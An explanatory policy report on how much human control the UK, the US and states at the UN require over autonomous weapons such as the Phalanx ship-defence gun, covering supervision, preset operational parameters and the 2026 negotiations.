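# Human control over AI-enabled weapons: supervision, preset limits and defences faster than human reaction

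## How weapons select targets and where a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening. An engagement is one use of force against one target, such as firing at one missile. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and shells. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Governments, military lawyers and campaign groups disagree about how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, and especially about whether people must exercise it during each engagement or beforehand, by fixing limits within which the weapon may fire.

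The Phalanx is a gun that defends ships at close range, and its crew can switch it to automatic. It has six 20-millimetre barrels and carries its own search radar, tracking radar and computer on a single mount. The US Navy first installed it in 1980. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles (US Navy, *MK 15*, 2021). It is meant to stop what other defences have missed, and *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the navy wanted automated responses faster than human reactions.

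A U.S. Navy training manual from 2000 describes two main modes. In manual mode, the computer finds a threat and displays a "recommend fire" message, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer determines which object is a threat, fires at it and assesses the result, while the operator can use an override to break off the engagement.

### One engagement in automatic mode

Someone must first load the Phalanx gun and switch it to automatic. It does not fire on standby, the mode it was in when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987. The crew can also change some of the gun's limits in advance. For air defences more generally, according to SIPRI, operators enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and the system uses them to mark out zones where it can safely fire.

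Next, the search radar detects an incoming missile at about 10 nautical miles, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, and the computer starts a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. Nobody has to approve this step. From then on, a supervisor can watch the track, compare it with data from the ship's other sensors, and take the gun out of automatic.

The computer identifies targets crudely, by comparing the track with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target. The Phalanx checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it threatens to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. Published accounts differ over the second test. According to SIPRI, the object must be on course to hit the ship, while NavWeaps says it need only be able to manoeuvre to hit the ship, which would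 include many more passing objects. Neither version of the test establishes what the object is. The gun also does not recognise the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could fit the profile.

A person can narrow that profile beforehand by adjusting the speed limits. On the newer Block 1B model, the operator can also look at the target through a camera before engaging it, according to manufacturer RTX's product page, *Last line of defense*, but this helps only if there is time to look.

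The tracking radar locks on at about five miles, and the computer, which can process up to six threats at once, sets the target's priority. Close-in weapons generally engage the most imminent threat first, following rules that engineers wrote long before the ship sailed. A supervisor who disagrees with the choice can veto it.

The gun opens fire at about two miles. In manual mode it needs the operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless somebody stops it. Its tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer steers the rounds on to the target.

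A supervisor has very little time to intervene. According to the Navy manual, less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it, and such missiles fly at speeds from Mach 0.9 to more than Mach 2 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). A missile covers the three miles between lock-on and firing in about 18 seconds at Mach 0.9 and about eight seconds at Mach 2. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the track, judge whether it really is a missile, and reach the override.

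In the last step, assessment, the computer counts the target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat, or ceases fire and goes on searching. Nobody has to authorise later engagements, because the original decision to switch to automatic covers them. The magazine also limits how long the gun can keep firing, since its 1,550 rounds last only about 20 seconds at the full rate of fire.

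### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe this division of labour by where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select targets and fire by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects targets and fires without any human input. By these definitions, a Phalanx operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

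Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" mislead unless the speaker says which loop is meant. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile, so the pilot is in the loop. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, finds the target and steers into it, and the pilot is out of that loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of the system that manages its speed and following distance.

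Human control of the Phalanx divides in the same way. A captain who orders the gun into automatic is in the loop for the decision to defend the ship. The operator, who can override the gun, is on the loop for each engagement. Both are out of the loop that steers the rounds.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that the phrases set no standard for the quality of the human's part. The army's land version of the Phalanx, called C-RAM, shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies each target, so a human is formally in the loop. But one former operator told DiNapoli that this "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Human Rights Watch looks at substance instead, and counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. That test is hard to apply consistently. Human Rights Watch itself classed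 existing automatic missile defences as precursors to fully autonomous weapons, although some of them leave their supervisors only seconds.

In real-time supervision, a person watches the system while it operates and can approve, stop or override an engagement. Operational parameters are limits that people set before or during use on target types, area, duration, number of engagements and conditions for firing. A Phalanx in automatic mode with an attentive operator is subject to both kinds of control, but a faster missile leaves the operator less time to intervene, so control depends more on the parameters.

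### Fixed rules, learned recognition and recommendations

None of the steps above needs AI in the current sense. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules to predictable results, from machine-learning systems, which derive their decisions from data, often in ways that people cannot follow. The Phalanx tests are fixed rules, so an engineer can work out whether a given track would pass, and an operator who raises the minimum speed knows what that excludes.

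To build machine-learned target recognition, developers take many labelled examples, such as images of tanks and lorries, and adjust a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model then scores each new image for how likely it is to show a tank, using a rule that nobody wrote. An operator who raises the score needed for firing makes the weapon more selective, but cannot tell from the setting which objects will still pass. Tests can estimate how often the model errs on images like those tested, but they are a weaker guide to how it will perform in unfamiliar weather or against unfamiliar camouflage. Learned recognition therefore makes it harder to control a weapon through preset limits, because such control depends on foreseeing what the weapon will do within them.

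Learning and autonomy are nonetheless separate properties. The Phalanx can run autonomously on fixed rules. The Switchblade 300, a small munition that a soldier launches from a tube and flies into a target, has object-recognition software, but its manufacturer says an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if a civilian enters the area. Watts cautions that outsiders generally cannot verify what the operator does, and so cannot tell whether a given system is an autonomous weapon.

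AI that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, because a person decides whether to attack, but changing a setting can bring the same system within it. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars and weapons, can work as a decision aid that shows the operator a "recommend engage" display. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons itself. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accordingly treats autonomy as a function that makers can add to a tank, a ship or an aircraft. Even when a system only recommends targets, the operator may not make an independent judgement because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

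### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any of these weapons. Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula sets that threshold, so someone has to judge it. The duty of precautions obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to carry out an earlier weapons review, examining whether the use of a new weapon would break international law.

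People can carry out some of these duties long before the weapon fires. C-RAM fires over land, for instance, so the army gave it rounds that self-destruct in the air, which keeps live ammunition from landing on friendly areas. Other duties depend on facts that may change after the weapon is switched on, such as whether an airliner has strayed from its route.

### The origin of "meaningful human control"

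The best-known phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons review. The group's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) responded to an apparent inconsistency in British policy. The government had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had added that this would be entirely legal if the system could apply the law properly. The group replied that a promise of human control meant little without some account of what the human does, and it called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

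It set out minimum requirements for information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control is no longer meaningful once a weapon is carrying out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. Article 36 (2015) later made the point about information more bluntly, writing that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

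People soon began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observed that they might then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. This difference matters for the Phalanx. A crew that can switch the gun on and off controls the weapon, but it is much less clear whether the crew controls each attack when the gun moves from one missile to the next without a fresh order.

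Article 36 noted that defenders of ships' anti-missile guns call their use lawful because the operator understands what the sensors respond to and controls where and for how long the system runs. The group objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits so that they secured meaningful control of the individual attack. It said that somebody will always set certain parameters and that this alone is not sufficient. Two months later, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister cited that same safeguard to reassure the House of Commons, saying that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters.

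Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at an armoured vehicle. SIPRI judges the time available far too short for a person to authorise or supervise the shot. With a reaction time of 300 milliseconds, such a system can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. The crew can turn the system on before the fight and shut it down if it malfunctions. This raises the question of whether an earlier human decision can count as control when nobody can intervene in time.

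## What British and American policy requires

Neither Britain nor the United States requires a person to approve each shot an automatic weapon fires. Both governments ask for human involvement appropriate to the situation and let officials decide what is appropriate. They differ over what can count as control once the weapon is running. The British government accepts preset limits as a form of control in their own right, whereas the Pentagon exempts ship defences from its most demanding review only if an operator can still intervene.

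### The British statement of 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out policy on all military AI, from office software to missiles, and covers weapons in one page and a short annex. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but it insists on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets".

It then says that this involvement "could" take the form of real-time human supervision or control exercised by setting the system's operational parameters. The "or" means that a weapon can meet the standard through parameters alone, and "could" allows for other forms of involvement that the ministry does not name. The statement does not specify who should set the parameters, how narrow they must be, or how long before an attack they may be set.

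The ministry argues that people can keep "satisfactory and rigorous" control without always supervising in real time, and that requiring such supervision may unnecessarily limit a weapon's performance. Its one example is defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, which are missiles or glide vehicles that manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need a system that detects the threat and opens fire faster than a human could react.

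The ministry presents this as an example of human control. But if nobody can react before the system fires, control over the first shot has to come entirely from the parameters and the design and testing behind them. Although the example is defensive, the rule it illustrates also allows the same two forms of human involvement for a weapon that searches for tanks.

The ministry makes a firmer commitment in Annex C, which deals with lethal autonomous weapons. It says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are unacceptable. It also says that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. It opposes systems that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" and holds that nobody could use them in keeping with the basic principles of international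 humanitarian law.

A weapon's lifecycle runs from initial design to retirement. Spreading human involvement across it makes the commitment stricter in one way, because an attentive operator cannot make up for careless design or testing. It also makes the commitment looser, because the weapon may need no human involvement when it fires if people have done enough beforehand.

This helps to explain how the ministry can reject "fully autonomous" weapons while defending the use of systems that fire without anyone approving the shot. A gun such as the Phalanx, in automatic mode, is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but by the British account it need not be fully autonomous, because people tested it, set its limits and switched it on.

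### Attempts to pin the phrase down

Less than three months after the statement appeared, a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would elaborate on "context-appropriate human involvement", so that officers would have guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*, replied for the ministry that officials and military colleagues were still working out how to apply the policy, and that this work would include elaborating the phrase. Goldie also pointed to weapons reviews by serving military lawyers, whose findings feed into the instructions for using each system. Such a review can give an officer the limits of one weapon, but not a general test for how much human involvement is enough.

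Witnesses later pointed to the same gap before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, called the phrase a constructive start but said that the work of establishing what it means "has yet to be done". Taniel Yusef, of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the ministry had not said which contexts it had in mind, who would decide what was appropriate, how they would measure it, or how anyone else could verify the result. Yusef preferred "meaningful human control" and recommended a paper by Article 36, which sits on the campaign's steering committee, as a guide to what governments should ban or restrict.

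Laura Nolan, a software engineer who also works with the campaign, used an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to show how even simple automation can fail because of context. A navy pilot on a training flight selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected that something was blocking the chosen launch tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. The switch would have been helpful in combat, but the software had no way to detect that this was an exercise.

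Nolan's story suggests that people have to foresee the relevant differences between contexts and build them into the limits, because the machine will not detect them. Nolan therefore welcomed British policy's attention to limits on time and space, but also wanted limits on target profiles and on the surroundings in which a weapon operates. The campaign's main concern was weapons that use people as target profiles, and it was not asking anyone to give up missile defences. The witnesses' dispute with the ministry was therefore mainly about a phrase loose enough to cover much more than guns that shoot down missiles.

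In its December 2023 report, the committee recommended that the government adopt the usual definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon, but limited to lethal force. It also acknowledged that context-appropriate control was hard to define, since it depends on the complexity and transparency of the system, the operator's training, and where, when and for how long the weapon is used.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers declined to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons. They feared that campaigners and other states would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. They said such a ban would threaten British defence interests at a time of war in Ukraine. They also objected that the committee's definition was based only on what a system could do, not on the controls around it. A ban using that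 definition might cover a system because it was capable of acting autonomously, even if people had prevented it from doing so.

This second objection is stronger, because a definition based on capability does cover a gun whose automatic mode the crew has locked. But fear of a treaty is a reason to avoid making a commitment, and it doesn't help an officer work out what the existing commitment means.

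The government explained that "context-appropriate" means the type and timing of human involvement depend on factors such as the weapon's purpose, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats and the risks in the system's behaviour. An engagement at sea, or the use of a high-speed air defence system, might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. "Human involvement" covers every point at which qualified and authorised people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit the system. The government's examples were testing and operator training before use, setting parameters and monitoring performance during use, and reports and investigations after use.

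That is more than the 2022 statement offered, and the contrast between sea and city gives a commander some guidance. However, the list is very broad. It includes investigation after an attack, which may improve the next attack but comes too late to control the one being investigated. The government also did not say which of these activities are optional.

The government told the committee that research on the question was continuing, including joint work with NATO and Britain's closest intelligence allies. The ministry's laboratory, Dstl, contributed to the training card that distinguishes the pilot's loop from the missile's.

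The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which included Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, helped to shape the general ethical principles in the 2022 statement. But the ministry recorded that the panel had no part in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. When the Lords committee asked for the panel to have a wider remit, the government answered that the panel's terms of reference already covered the subject.

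### What JSP 936 adds

The most detailed public rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. A joint service publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the whole of British defence. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

In the cover note, the ministry bases its policy on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry thus adopts the campaigners' phrase as the aim and keeps its own phrase as the means of reaching it. This sets a minimum, at least on paper, because an arrangement that suits the circumstances still fails if it does not give people meaningful control.

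Article 36 first asked for human control over individual attacks, but the ministry now asks, in a note on autonomous systems, for meaningful control over "the operation and effects of the autonomous system". The second kind of control is easier to claim for a gun that moves from one missile to the next without a new order, as long as the gun stays within its limits and hits what the crew meant it to hit.

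Suppose a navy team wants to add machine-learned target recognition to a ship's gun. The team must define the context in which the software will operate, and explain it to the operators and to the officials responsible for the risk. It must also have measures to keep the system's behaviour within limits, which can concern place, time or function. For this gun, the limits might confine it to a stretch of open sea, the hours of an expected attack, and objects approaching above a certain speed.

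For each agreed context of use, someone must then set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, the team must re-examine this arrangement. The team must also analyse how it has divided tasks between people and software in each of the gun's modes, and show that people remain in control of the gun's effects and accountable for them. It must define and demonstrate how the software responds to inputs it was not designed for but might reasonably encounter, such as an unfamiliar type of aircraft.

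The project then receives an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm once safeguards are in place. The rating determines who must approve the project. Projects with critical or severe risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Those with major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, and those with lesser risks stay within the service or organisation concerned. AI used to apply physical force receives special attention, but the level of risk still determines how senior the approver must be.

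Each of the main defence organisations must also appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and give the ministry a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. If Britain buys the software abroad, that officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

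These rules turn "operational parameters" into a set of tasks with named people responsible for them, but they contain no figures. The ministry does not say how long a weapon may run unattended, how many engagements one decision may cover, or how many seconds an operator needs for supervision to be real. It declines on principle to list acceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something and not on what it does. It also describes the rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and allows projects that cannot yet comply to record the risk and plan a route to compliance. Outsiders can therefore learn from JSP 936 which questions officials must answer, but they cannot tell which answers officials would reject.

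### The American directive

American policy is older than British policy and more specific about defensive weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense replaced that text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The British government will not define "autonomous weapon system", but the Pentagon does. Its definition is essentially the usual one, and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. An operator who sets a gun to fire at anything fast and incoming has therefore not selected the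 targets, so the Phalanx is autonomous in automatic mode, however closely its crew is watching.

The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to the design of the weapon and does not require anyone to approve each engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) used the same words, and neither edition explains what level is appropriate, so on this point the American standard is as vague as the British one. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

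The Pentagon does, however, add some firmer requirements to its vague rule. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. This is close to what the British ministry means by operational parameters, but the Pentagon also specifies what should happen when a limit is about to fail. The weapon must also show its status clearly and give operators a plain procedure for switching its functions on and off.

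A new autonomous weapon normally also needs a senior review. Three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that the way the weapon selects targets takes account of the risk to everything that is not a target. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the setting in which the weapon will operate, the process starts again.

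### The exemption for supervised defences

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review. For a ship's automatic defences, the exemption applies when all of these conditions hold:

- An operator supervises the weapon. Its design must let the operator intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned.
- The weapon selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
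- Its use is local defence, to intercept an attempted attack that is either time-critical or a saturation attack, in which the enemy tries to overwhelm the defence with numbers.
- It protects a platform with people on board, such as a ship, or a fixed installation with people in it.

The Pentagon counts networked defence as "local", so one vessel's weapon could protect another. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These too may engage only materiel, but the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack.

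The glossary to the directive defines "operator-supervised" but not "time-critical", "saturation" or "local defense". It also does not specify how much damage is unacceptable. Much depends on how these terms are interpreted, because a broad reading of "time-critical" would cover almost any missile attack on a ship.

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review, in which three officials from outside the weapon's programme scrutinise it. It still has to allow appropriate human judgement, pass realistic tests and undergo a legal review, and its crew has to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must also require a written record of why the exemption applies, ideally made both before development and before the weapon enters service. Regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for another purpose.

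In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the senior reviewers. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out a provision for the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so that the rules keep pace with AI. The memorandum is addressed to the "Secretary of War" because the administration has given the defence department a second name.

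A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to the haste. He took the order's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as a sign that the Pentagon might shorten its testing or weaken the role of human judgement. He warned that weapons rushed into service could hit American or allied troops, and that an enemy might provoke such an accident to make host countries close their bases to US forces. In the same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

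Analysts disagreed about how much the definition of an autonomous weapon needed to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued for widening it to include the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that does the damage. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wanted the existing definitions updated instead. The wider definition would matter for ships, because a shared combat system increasingly controls their guns and missiles.

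The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive, and so whether the exemption for supervised defences still stands in its 2023 form.

The Pentagon has speeded up approval of defensive weapons against drones through a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should now finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders are to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The department said that the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor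 it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### What each policy would let a captain do

A captain at sea who expects a missile attack might switch a gun like the Phalanx to automatic, with an operator at the override. Both navies could allow this under the 2022 British statement and the 2023 American directive. The American directive's exemption describes this case. Under the British statement, either supervision or parameters could be enough, and here the captain has both.

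JSP 936, the British rulebook on AI, might not apply to the Phalanx gun. It distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which perform only pre-programmed actions, and the Phalanx seems to be automated because it applies fixed tests. In that case, the broader 2022 statement, the weapons review and the rules of engagement would govern the captain's use of it. If engineers added learned target recognition, the JSP 936 requirements for risk ratings and documented contexts would apply. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does, so the Phalanx counts as autonomous with or without AI.

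The two policies differ more when an attack is too fast for the operator. A British captain could rely on the parameters alone if the officials who approved the system had accepted them as sufficient. An American captain could do so without senior review only if the weapon still counted as operator-supervised. A system that fires before anyone can react might qualify if the operator could halt it before a malfunction did unacceptable damage, for example by preventing a second and third launch. But if one mistaken shot could bring down an airliner, preventing the next one would be of little use. American policy would still allow a weapon that failed this test if the three senior officials approved it or the deputy secretary waived the review.

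Suppose the captain then sails from open ocean into a strait beneath a busy air route. For a British gun with AI in it, moving to a context outside those already agreed means reviewing how people control it. The British government has accepted that surroundings affect how much autonomy is suitable. The American exemption does not depend on how crowded the sky is, so under that policy the captain would have to rely on the rules of engagement, the duty to use the weapon with appropriate care, and whatever limits on area and time the crew could set.

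The American exemption covers only materiel targets, so a captain could not rely on it to let an automatic weapon pick out and fire on raiders climbing the side of the ship. Such a weapon would need senior approval before development and again before it entered service. The British statement has no separate rule for weapons that target people. The ministry would judge them case by case, under the same two forms of human involvement that it applies to weapons that target missiles.

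## What states have agreed at the United Nations

Governments have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade about how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument. The elements require people to control lethal autonomous weapons but allow indirect control, which leaves room for limits set in advance. The elements are not legally binding, and states have not decided whether the eventual instrument will be.

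### The draft of December 2025

The group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). States had provisionally accepted its wording, but no part would count as agreed until they had agreed on the whole text. The central provision was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, which makes control a means of obeying the law rather than a separate duty.

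British policy uses the same adjective. Belgium later said that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise, because Belgium and many other states had started from "meaningful human control". Its remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of a debate in the final week of talks. These transcripts are produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records, so they are a better guide to a state's position than to its exact words.

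Under the December draft, states "should" secure human judgement and control through measures including these:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
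- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- People can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Most of these measures are operational parameters, and none requires an operator to watch the weapon. The deactivation measure comes closest, but its wording includes "and/or", so a munition that destroyed itself after a set time would satisfy it without anyone supervising.

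The draft also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control throughout the weapon's lifecycle. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed for binding language on this point at the March 2026 session.

### How "context-appropriate" dropped out

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its main provision no longer included the adjective and called for "human judgement and control". Norway pointed out that the draft also made clear this did not necessarily mean constant direct control.

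In the final week the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Under this proposal, people could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. The proposal moved context to a separate paragraph, as one of the factors to consider along with the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.

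The word order mattered because it changed what "human" applied to. Israel said that "human judgement and control", read as a single idea, leads people to expect continuous human control over a running weapon. It said people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Pakistan feared that if only the judgement is expressly human, someone could argue that the machine may supply the control. Britain favoured the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Sri Lanka objected most to "indirectly", which it called a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision.

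States also disagreed about what people must be able to do once the weapon is running. Norway thought the chair's wording suggested that a decision before activation is enough. It accepted that this is sometimes true, but argued that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates.

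Singapore replied that the Irish requirement was impossible to put into practice. It gave the example of air defence, where an operator is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

Norway answered that the Irish wording required people to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law called for one, not to control it constantly. This answers part of Singapore's objection. An engagement lasting eight seconds may leave no time for a new legal judgement, but a crew that leaves a gun in automatic mode for hours has time to notice that an airliner has changed course and to switch the gun off. Pakistan supported Ireland, arguing that a commander can take every care and still have no means of constraining what the weapon does next.

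A week after the group adopted its report, states discussed it at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly" under the agreed elements, so the wording that Sri Lanka opposed survived. The chair and the United States spoke of control and human judgement, but neither they nor Italy mentioned Ireland's requirement or used "context-appropriate", which therefore appears to have been permanently dropped. It is unclear whether the separate paragraph on context survived. Sri Lanka had opposed that paragraph too, because armed forces could cite the operational context to lower the standard.

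### Which measures survived

The final report probably kept the language on a responsible chain of command. The United States, which wanted many other changes, said such a chain was always necessary under the rules on attacks, and critics of the report did not list it among the losses. But according to Human Rights Watch, the report dropped the reference to ethical considerations.

The limits on targets, duration and area probably also survived in some form, although China had wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. The limit on the number of engagements is less likely to have survived. The chair deleted it in the final week. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for the limit to be restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that making a weapon stop for new authorisation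 after a certain number of engagements is a very practical way to keep its results in line with what the commander intended. It is unclear whether the group restored the limit. It matters for a gun like the Phalanx, which can engage one missile after another on a single order.

Even the December version contained no figures. The ICRC told the group that the measures set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons.

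The largest loss appears to have been the rule against a system changing its own mission parameters. The United States had repeatedly called it problematic in practice and in law. Israel objected that software may lawfully update itself within limits people have already set. Belgium wanted a tighter rule, requiring that changes be approved by someone operating the weapon and not, for example, by an employee of the manufacturer.

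On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still referring to a paragraph on mission parameters, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair then stopped the clock so that the meeting could formally finish on the day its mandate ended, and the experts continued into the early hours of 5 September. At the preparatory meeting a week later, France said the report was missing elements, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters.

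This matters to any state that relies on preset limits, because they control a weapon only if the weapon cannot alter them. The Phalanx applies fixed tests and would not have broken the rule, but a weapon that learned during use might have. The July draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. If that prohibition was kept unchanged, it would still rule out a weapon that changed its limits unpredictably.

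Neither France nor Human Rights Watch lists timely deactivation among the provisions that were lost, so some version of it probably remains. The United States objected to "timely", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed deactivating a weapon, "to the extent feasible", once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. It also proposed a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible. This second measure would have come closer to real-time supervision than anything in the December list, but it would not have applied where a defence acts too fast for its operator to intervene.

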